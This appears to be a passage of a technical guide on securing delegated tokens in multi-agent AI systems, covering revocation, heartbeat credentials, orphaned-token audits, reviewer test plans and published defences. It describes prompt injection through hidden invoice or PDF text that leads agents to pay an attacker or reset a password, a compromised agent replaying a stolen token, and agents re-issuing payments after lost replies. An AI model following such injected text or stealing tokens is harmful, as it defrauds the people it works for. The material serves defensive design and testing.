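| cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| grant retired, no fence | 1 | accepted |
| grant retired and fence installed | 2 | refused in both |
| fence installed, then the program restarted | 1 | refused |
| fence installed, another process still using old data | 1 | refused |

The same action had already been scheduled in each method, so the difference comes from the fence. Retiring the grant alone prevented new authority but did not stop the scheduled action.

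A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results. The researchers then altered recorded traces in 44 ways, such as moving a message to after the grant's retirement, and recalculated the hashes so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44, so it was checking what the records meant as well as whether they had been changed.

However, the test was "provider-free". It sent no network requests and made no real payments. Its protected actions were inert records in a local file, and the names of outside services were only labels. The results show that the implementation follows its own rules in the chosen cases, but not that a bank or cloud provider could or would install such a fence. The paper's broader guarantee comes from a proof that assumes, among other things, that the company has listed every service, queue and channel the grant could reach.

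That assumption will be hard to meet in practice. If a provider offers no fence, no reliable status query and no guaranteed expiry, the verifier can only return "indeterminate". Alice's company could still use the central idea without the full protocol. The payments API could store the original grant's identifier with each queued payment and check that grant again just before sending the money.

### Heartbeat credentials

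Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which Saurabh Deochake proposed in May 2026, are another way to limit orphaned tokens. Zhu and Wang describe heartbeat credentials as a way to limit how long authority lasts after renewal stops. In a simple heartbeat design, a parent agent would regularly send its children proof that it is still running, and a child's credential would stop working soon after the proofs stopped.

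Suppose the coordinator sends a proof every 30 seconds and each proof is valid for 60 seconds. If the company shuts the coordinator down at 09:30, T1 and T2 stop working by 09:31. No server has to find them or notify the services that accept them. Vault's periodic tokens also expire when renewal stops, but the holder renews the token itself, so a compromised agent can keep its token valid. With heartbeats, the agent needs new proofs from its parent to do that.

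However, the children also stop when the parent goes offline for a reason unrelated to security. If the coordinator crashes at 09:25, all its agents lose their authority by 09:26, even though Alice has revoked nothing. A ten-minute window would survive most restarts but would also keep a stolen token usable for ten more minutes. The company has to choose between these risks, and a short window makes the most sense for payments.

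Orphaned tokens can last longer in longer chains. If the research agent vouches for the summariser with its own 60-second proofs, it could send one just before its authority ends. T3 would then last almost two minutes after the coordinator's last proof, and each further generation could add another minute. Capping each proof at the expiry of the parent's proof prevents this, for the same reason that the server caps the expiry of derived tokens.

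Heartbeats and quiescence solve different parts of the problem. A heartbeat limits how long a credential works but doesn't stop a payment that is already queued. Zhu and Wang accept a credential's expiry as evidence about that credential alone, and only if the service has a trustworthy clock and the limit covers derived work. Heartbeats also don't help if the attacker controls the coordinator, because the attacker can keep sending valid proofs.

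### An audit for orphaned tokens

The authorization server can find tokens that a revocation missed if its records include each token's parent. A list of current permissions is not enough. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation that authorises a manager agent, which in turn authorises a worker. If the organisation withdraws the manager's grant, the worker must stop unless it also has a separate grant from the organisation. Before the withdrawal, everyone's permissions are the same with or without that separate grant. The paper proves that with four agents and a single permission, at least 64 different sets of grants can produce the same current permissions and still require different decisions later.

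A database query is more reliable for this job than a language model given a summary of the logs, and it takes less compute. In the same paper, four open models judged pairs of such cases from short extracts of the event history, and each got at most 2 of 16 pairs right. When the researchers also supplied a trusted decision for each case, the models got 15 or 16 right. The extracts may have left out necessary facts, but models also made mistakes when their notes contained enough information.

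Alice's company could carry out the audit in seven steps:

1. Copy the token table before any clean-up job runs. Include refresh tokens and revoked tokens, and keep expired parents whose descendants might still be active.
2. For each active token, follow the parent links up to the original grant, and list every token that has a revoked ancestor.
3. List active tokens whose recorded parent is missing from the table. The server cannot show that these are legitimate.
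4. List active tokens with no recorded parent. Each should be an original grant or have a named owner, a purpose and an end date.
5. Compare the table with the services' logs. Look for requests that a service accepted after the server had revoked the token, and for identifiers that do not appear in the table at all.
6. Revoke the orphaned tokens, then search the services' queues for jobs that somebody started with them.
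7. Record why each token survived, and fix the cause.

If the table has one row per token, this query performs step 2:

```
WITH RECURSIVE lineage(token, ancestor) AS (
    SELECT jti, parent
    FROM tokens
    WHERE revoked_at IS NULL AND expires_at > now()
  UNION
    SELECT l.token, t.parent
    FROM lineage l JOIN tokens t ON t.jti = l.ancestor
)
SELECT l.token, l.ancestor
FROM lineage l JOIN tokens a ON a.jti = l.ancestor
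WHERE a.revoked_at IS NOT NULL;
```

The query pairs each active token with its parent, its parent's parent, and so on until there are no more ancestors. It keeps only the pairs in which the ancestor is revoked. If the table contains tokens from several issuers, the query should match on both the issuer and the jti.

Suppose the company revokes Alice's first grant at 09:30 and runs the audit at 09:50:

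| Token | Records | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | active, but T1 is revoked | orphaned, because the revocation missed it |
| T4 | revoked at 09:30, but the payments API accepted it at 09:33 | orphaned at the API for at least three minutes, probably because of a cache |
| U1 | active, and so is U0 | legitimate, from Alice's second job |
| N1 | active, no parent, marked "nightly backup" with an owner | parentless on purpose |
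| X7 | in the invoice service's log but not in the table | unknown, so find out who issued it |

The query finds T3 but not T4, because the authorization server has already marked T4 as revoked. Only the log comparison in step 5 shows that the API still accepted T4. This comparison requires services to log each token's jti. Small differences between clocks can also produce false findings, so a request that appears to have been accepted one second after a revocation may have been accepted before it.

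If a token can have several parents, the system needs an extra check after step 2, because another valid parent can be enough under the rule that Liu and colleagues propose in VERA.

In Vault, an administrator can list token accessors, which refer to tokens without revealing them, and look up each one. The result includes an "orphan" field. A value of true is usually harmless, because every ordinary login produces an orphan token. The administrator should therefore also check the "path" field, which shows how the token was created, and concentrate on orphans that did not come from a login. Batch tokens have no accessors, so they don't appear in the list.

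The clean-up warning in step 1 applies to Vault in particular. Its tidy operation finds tokens whose parents have disappeared from storage and turns them into orphans. Afterwards, a token that should have stopped working when its parent did has the same label as one that was deliberately made an orphan. HashiCorp says administrators generally need to run tidy only when upgrade notes or support staff suggest it. The list of accessors also needs protection, because anyone with the list and the right permissions can revoke every token on it.

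## Testing the defences, including against a tricked agent

An audit finds tokens that stayed valid after a revocation. A reviewer can look for the same weaknesses earlier by sending a test system requests it should refuse and a few it should accept. The eight tests below use Alice's tokens and the nine-step checklist.

| Test | What the reviewer sends | Expected result | Evidence in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
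| Unexpired replay | at 09:20, the research agent signs in as itself and presents T2 | refused at step 4 | T2's jti, with the research agent as client; no new token in the parent table |
| Mismatched subject and actor | the research agent presents T1 with a credential for the payments agent | refused at step 4 | both tokens' identifiers; a client that differs from the actor |
| Widened scope | the research agent presents T1 and asks for payments:create | refused at step 6 | the requested scope beside T1's scope |
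| Extended expiry | the payments agent exchanges T2 at 09:59 | accepted, with at most 60 seconds of life | a new token that expires at 10:00, like T2 |
| Excessive depth | the last agent in a chain of four actors tries to add a fifth | refused at step 8 | the chain's length and the limit |
| Revoked parent | after revoking T2, the reviewer exchanges it, and also presents an existing child of T2 to the payments API | both refused, the second within the API's agreed delay | the time of revocation and of the last request the API accepted |
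| Refresh after revocation | a client presents a refresh token whose ancestor the server has revoked | refused | the revoked ancestor's jti; no new access token |
| Honest retry | the payments agent loses a response and repeats the exchange with the same idempotency key | accepted, with the original token | two requests but only one new token |

Each test needs a fresh set of tokens, because several tests use up or revoke T2. Each bad request should have only one fault. If T2 had already expired, for example, the server would refuse the replay at step 2 and never reach the check being tested. The log therefore has to record the step at which the server refused. The reviewer should also run the payments agent's normal 09:30 request between attacks, because a server that refuses everything would pass most of the tests in the table.

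The replay test has two useful variants. In one, the reviewer exchanges T2 a second time, using the payments agent's own credentials and a new idempotency key. This should trigger the company's response to token reuse. In the other, the reviewer copies a token addressed to the payments API and presents it without the matching key. The API should refuse it.

To test revocation, the reviewer should revoke T2 while the payments agent is halfway through a batch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that revocation interrupt agents in the middle of long tasks, and revoking the token before work begins would not test that.

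Tests that send requests one at a time also miss race conditions. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) had eight workers try to use one authorization at once, raced revocation against execution 50 times for each of 282 actions, and killed and restarted processes at twelve points. A reviewer can run a smaller version by sending two requests to exchange T2 at the same time, then revoking T2 while a third is in progress.

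### Retries that lead to a second payment

The honest retry test counts tokens, so it can miss a duplicate payment, which matters more to Alice's company. Suppose the payments agent pays an invoice but the API's reply gets lost. The agent may start again, request a new token with a new idempotency key and pay the same invoice. The supplier is then paid twice, even though each token was used correctly.

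Xu and colleagues measured how often agents do this. They gave three families of language models 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made the outcome of each uncertain in four ways. In 10,152 runs, the agents proposed the same action again 39.8% of the time:

| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs in which the agent repeated the action |
|---|---|
| lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| timeout | 46% |
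| ambiguous result | 31% |
| delegation or restart | 24% |

A server that issued single-use tokens refused every used token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. The proposed remedy is a lasting record that combines the exact action, the user's confirmation and how many times the action may happen. A repeated request is matched to the existing record instead of creating new authority, and the payment service receives the same key on every attempt.

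Of the two versions tested, one sends the agent a signed description of the authorization, and the other keeps everything on the server. Both prevented all the duplicates, so the protection comes from the stored record and not from the token's format. When the service that performed the action ignored the key, duplicates occurred again. The reviewer should therefore extend the honest retry test to the bank by dropping the API's reply after the API has paid, letting the agent recover in its own way, and checking that only one payment exists.

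### Which published tests replayed an unexpired token

Several papers report perfect scores against attacks that include replay, but some of these tests used expired tokens. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, tested the Agent Identity Protocol, in which an agent that delegates adds a signed block to the token. The tests covered six types of attack, with 100 attempts each:

| Attack | Agent Identity Protocol | Ordinary signed JWT |
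|---|---|---|
| tool outside the delegated scope | rejected | rejected |
| delegation beyond the maximum depth | rejected | accepted |
| replay of an expired token | rejected | rejected |
| signature from the wrong key | rejected | rejected |
| delegation with no stated purpose | rejected | accepted |
| altered token | rejected | rejected |

The protocol rejected all 600 attempts, while ordinary JWTs stopped four of the six types of attack. But the token in the replay test had expired 60 seconds earlier, so the test measured only the expiry check. Prakash describes the protection against replay as partial. While a token is valid, the protocol relies on connection encryption and nonces to stop a thief from using a copy. Version 1 also has no working revocation check, so it could not pass the revocation tests in the reviewer's table.

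The comparison with JWTs is less favourable to the protocol than it looks. Ordinary JWT checks missed two attack types because the standard has no rules about delegation depth or stated purpose, but an issuer could add rules for both. Repeating each attack 100 times also adds little evidence when the same rule produces the same result every time.

The SentinelAgent benchmark has 20 replay and timing scenarios, and the example given is again an expired token. Patil reports that the system caught all 20 by checking which API calls the agent was allowed to make, so each scenario included a forbidden call that the system would have blocked even with a fresh token. The system also passed a separate set of 29 robustness tests, which included replayed and revoked tokens, but it is unclear from the description whether the replayed tokens were still valid.

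*Delegation Without Trust* comes closer to the theft of T2. It presents and tests a broker that issues a narrower token at each delegation and ties each token to the identity of the receiving program. The broker refused all 11 kinds of attack it was tested against. In one, the attacker presented a stolen token unchanged. That token was presumably still valid, because expired tokens were tested separately. In another, an agent tried to delegate a token that belonged to a different agent, much as the research agent did with T2. The paper acknowledges, however, that the stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

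Xu and colleagues ran the largest relevant test. For each of their 282 actions, a thief tried to use an authorization before its rightful holder did, and both versions of their system rejected every attempt. Neither this system nor the broker is an OAuth authorization server, so the results support tying tokens to their holders but do not show how a particular OAuth product would treat T2.

### How far the defences limit a compromised agent

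Tests of the broker also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do. In 2,000 random scenarios, an agent with an ordinary bearer token could reach all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5, which matched its assigned task. The 8,100 figure reflects only the size of the simulation, but the 1.5 should stay low in a larger system because it depends on the task. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. This is reassuring about the code but provides little evidence about delegation, since any sound signature check should do the same.

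SentinelAgent's main test has 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests. The system stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate request. It checks each delegation at three points:

1. Before the delegation, a language classifier compares the new task with the user's original goal.
2. During the work, a proxy allows only listed API calls.
3. Afterwards, a validator allows only listed types of output.

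The proxy stopped 130 attacks and the output check stopped the other 20, so the perfect score did not depend on the classifier. The classifier caught only 3 of 23 carefully reworded malicious requests. Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and built the attack categories so that at least one check could catch each. The system also blocked all 119 attacks in five further evaluations (the paper's text gives 120), but only 15 of those attacks came from language-model agents.

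In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) used two public prompt-injection benchmarks, which makes their results easier to compare with other work. AgentCap stands between an agent and its tools. The agent proposes a call, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a short-lived token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before passing on the call.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
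|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

The tests used 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. On tasks with no attack, AgentCap reduced the completion rate by between 2.0 and 7.2 percentage points. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so small differences may be due to chance. They wrote the policies themselves before the tests, and they left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

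AgentCap also rejected nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This is the most relevant result for parent-token validation. However, nine attempts is a small sample, and AgentCap's session rule would not distinguish between two agents working on the same job.

### Prototypes and real deployments

All of these scores come from the authors' own prototypes:

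| Work | What the tests ran on | Replay of an unexpired token |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash | prototype on one computer | no |
| Patil | prototype of about 350 lines, with the author's own benchmark | unclear |
| Suresh and Gao | prototype with public benchmarks | reuse in another session |
| *Delegation Without Trust* | prototype of about 160 lines | yes, apparently |
| Xu and colleagues | prototype with a database | yes, for 282 actions |

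Some tests used live language models, which made the requests more realistic, but the systems tested were still prototypes. Prakash ran ten delegations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds, which is good evidence that the checks add little delay. A company's network, old software and configuration mistakes could still cause problems that no test on one computer would reveal.

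*Delegation Without Trust* also examined four products that developers already use. Its authors ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the paper's eight security requirements, such as narrowing authority at each delegation. MCP partly met some, but had no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. The authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and they have not released the broker, but developers can check the findings about the public frameworks themselves.

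Measurements of live systems are less encouraging. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The survey did not test parent-token validation, but it suggests that many operators have not completed even step 1 of the checklist.

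### A wrong payment with a valid token

At 09:40 the research agent reads an invoice from a regular supplier. Hidden text in the invoice says that the supplier has changed banks and gives an attacker's account as the new one. No attacker controls any of the agents this time. The research agent includes the new account in its findings, and the payments agent sends money to it.

The payments agent uses the token from its legitimate 09:30 exchange and proves that it holds the right key, so the request passes the payments API's checks.

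Parent-token validation cannot detect the fraud because it compares tokens, and the account number is not in any of them. T2 and its child would have been the same if the agent had paid the real supplier. The only difference is in the payment request, which the agent writes after the last exchange.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden instructions lead the agent to change a customer's email address and request a password reset. Every credential is valid, but nobody asked for the change. Patil concedes that an attack would pass all three of SentinelAgent's checks if it used a permitted API call, produced a permitted type of output and had a harmless-sounding description. The payment to the attacker meets all three conditions.

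### Possession and continuity

Gallo offers a way to describe what the token checks miss. Proof of possession establishes that an agent holds a credential that permits an action. Gallo's alternative, Proof-of-Continuity, also requires the action to continue the request that caused it. In the paper's notation, a privilege is an operation o on a resource r, and an event also has a lineage ℓ, the sequence of steps that led to it:

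```
privilege = (o, r)
event     = (o, r, ℓ)
```

A rule based only on possession ignores ℓ. It must therefore give the same answer for two events with the same operation and resource, even if one came from Alice's request and the other from somebody else's. Proof-of-Continuity accepts a step only if the previous step caused it and its authority is no greater:

```
C_(i+1) ⊆ C_i
```

C_i is the set of privileges available at step i, and C_0 is the authority in the original request. Parent-token validation applies a similar rule to issuing tokens. But the payments agent can use its last token many times, and the parent link does not connect each payment to the instruction that caused it.

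Gallo describes an agent permitted only to summarise a document. If hidden text tells the agent to delete files, the deletion is invalid because the original request did not include it. The wrong payment is harder to stop, because Alice did authorise payments. If C_0 permits payments to any account, it permits payments to the attacker's. The payment also follows from her request, since the invoice was one of those she asked the agents to handle. Continuity would stop the payment only if C_0 listed the accounts the agents could pay, or if the system had some other way to separate Alice's instructions from text in an invoice.

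The paper's claim that a confused deputy is "impossible" therefore applies only to valid behaviour within the model, which assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next. Gallo leaves the construction of that evidence to other work. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker might persuade an agent to treat an action as its own idea instead of part of the request. The action would then start a new lineage with the agent's full privileges.

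In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities, Hardy's remedy, cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. Capabilities work well when an attacker explicitly names a target, as in the compiler story, but can fail when the attacker influences the deputy's choice indirectly. Making capabilities sufficient would require restrictions so strong that they considered the resulting language useless for almost all practical purposes. They proposed tracking where data came from and what it influenced. By their broader standard, an invoice that changes the destination of a payment would probably count as an attack, even though the payment is within the original authority.

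Capability researchers were still discussing the limits of such proofs in July 2026. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out the problem. William Leslie replied that a programmer can recreate it by letting a client choose from the deputy's own capabilities. Mark Miller wrote that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only through capabilities, but that many normal programs do not meet this condition. The thread is about capabilities in general and does not mention Gallo's paper.

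Gallo may also have a commercial interest in the model. *Provenance Identity Continuity (PIC)* (Gallo and Radesca, 2026) lists them both as co-founders of Nitro Agility, the company credited with the material. This does not affect the mathematics, but independent tests would make the practical claims more convincing.

### One client's consent used for another

Parent-token validation can also fail to help because the original grant is false. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes such a case involving an MCP proxy, a server that connects many agents to an outside service. Suppose Alice uses a proxy to connect an agent to an online accounting service:

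1. Alice approves the connection. The accounting service stores a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control for receiving authorization codes.
3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts a connection for the new client. When she opens it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
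4. The proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the accounting service as Alice.

The attack works because the proxy uses the same client ID for everyone when it contacts the accounting service, so the service cannot tell the attacker's client from Alice's agent. The attack also requires that the proxy lets clients register themselves and does not ask for consent for each client.

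The attacker's token is the first in its family, so it has no parent to check. Any token derived from it could have a correct parent reference, a suitable scope and an early enough expiry, but would still depend on a grant that Alice never made.

The guidance requires the proxy to get Alice's consent for each client before contacting the outside service. The consent page must name the client, list the requested access and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy must then check that this address exactly matches the registered one. A cookie that records only that Alice has consented is not enough. The protocol's 28 July 2026 version deprecates this form of self-registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

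A reviewer can test per-client consent with two clients and one browser. After approving the first client, the reviewer opens a link for the second. The proxy should show a consent page that names the second client, and its log should contain no authorization code for that client until the reviewer approves it.

### Requiring both the user and the agent to have permission

The direct remedy for a confused deputy is to check the permissions of both the user and the agent. Inckot's *Who's Driving?* describes a gateway from the company Runlayer that allows a tool call only if the user's policy and the agent's policy both permit it. The gateway also checks on every request that the user's delegation is still active, so a revocation takes effect at the next call.

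This check would stop the salary query described in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because the employee has no access to the database, but not the wrong payment, because Alice and the payments agent are both allowed to create payments. It is still worth having because it is simple and covers a common mistake, though Inckot's slides give no test results.

### Limits on tool arguments

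A company can also restrict a call's arguments. AgentCap lets a policy mark an argument, such as a payment's recipient, as sensitive. AgentCap then rejects any value for that argument that comes only from an untrusted source. If the attacker's account appears only in the invoice, AgentCap blocks the payment.

This is difficult because invoices normally contain account numbers. Alice's company would need a register of suppliers' accounts and a rule that the payments API pays only those accounts. A person would then confirm new suppliers and changes of bank by another route, such as by calling a number already on file. This adds work only when an account is added or changed.

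The policy also has to cover the right arguments. AgentCap's example policy for banking restricts the recipient but not the amount, so hidden text could still trick the agent into overpaying a real supplier. Suresh and Gao found that some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used unrestricted arguments, and some used fields the policy had failed to label. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

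Limits that are too narrow block legitimate work. Progent, a system in which a language model writes the limits for each task, often rejected legitimate values that the model had left out. In AgentDojo's tests with attacks, agents using GPT-4o completed 59.64% of the users' tasks under Progent and 74.88% under AgentCap.

Wrong labels can remove the protection. When Xu and colleagues deliberately treated outside data as coming from the user, 9,020 of 9,584 security tests led to an unsafe action. The supplier register therefore needs stronger protection than the agents that read it, and no agent should be able to update it from an invoice.

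### Approval of a specific transaction

The remaining option is to ask Alice to approve the exact payment. For important actions, SC Media's article recommends that the agent prepare a draft and that a separate tool carry it out after checking the session and the draft's age. The article treats human approval as optional, but payments should usually require it, because an agent tricked by hidden text into preparing a draft could also be tricked into submitting it a moment later.

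The same article proposes a signed digest that links each tool call to the user's request and the declared operation. This would catch the agent that changes an email address when asked for a summary. If the declared operation were simply "create payment", the signed data would also have to include the account and the amount to catch the wrong payment.

Alice's approval might cover 480 euros to a particular account for one invoice. The payments API should refuse the payment if the agent later changes any of those details. It should also accept the approval only once. The lasting record from Xu and colleagues makes this possible even when an agent retries. The approval page should take the account from the actual payment request and compare it with the supplier register. If the page showed only the agent's summary, Alice might approve a payment to "our usual supplier" without seeing the new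 account.

| Control | Payment to the attacker's account | Salaries the user may not see | Second payment after a lost reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-token validation | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| User and agent both permitted | not stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| Limits on arguments | stopped if the account must be in the register | depends on the policy | not stopped |
| Approval of one exact payment | stopped if Alice notices the account | not relevant | stopped if the approval works only once |

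If Alice had to approve every payment, she would lose much of the benefit of using agents and would probably stop reading the details after the first few dozen. A reasonable compromise is to let the agents pay registered accounts up to a set amount and require approval for larger payments. A new or changed account should first go through the register.

The reviewer can test this arrangement with two planted invoices from a registered supplier. One has a changed account number, so the API should refuse to pay it and log both accounts. The other has the right account but an amount above the limit, so the API should hold the payment until Alice approves it. If the agent then raises the amount by one euro, the API should refuse the payment and log the difference.
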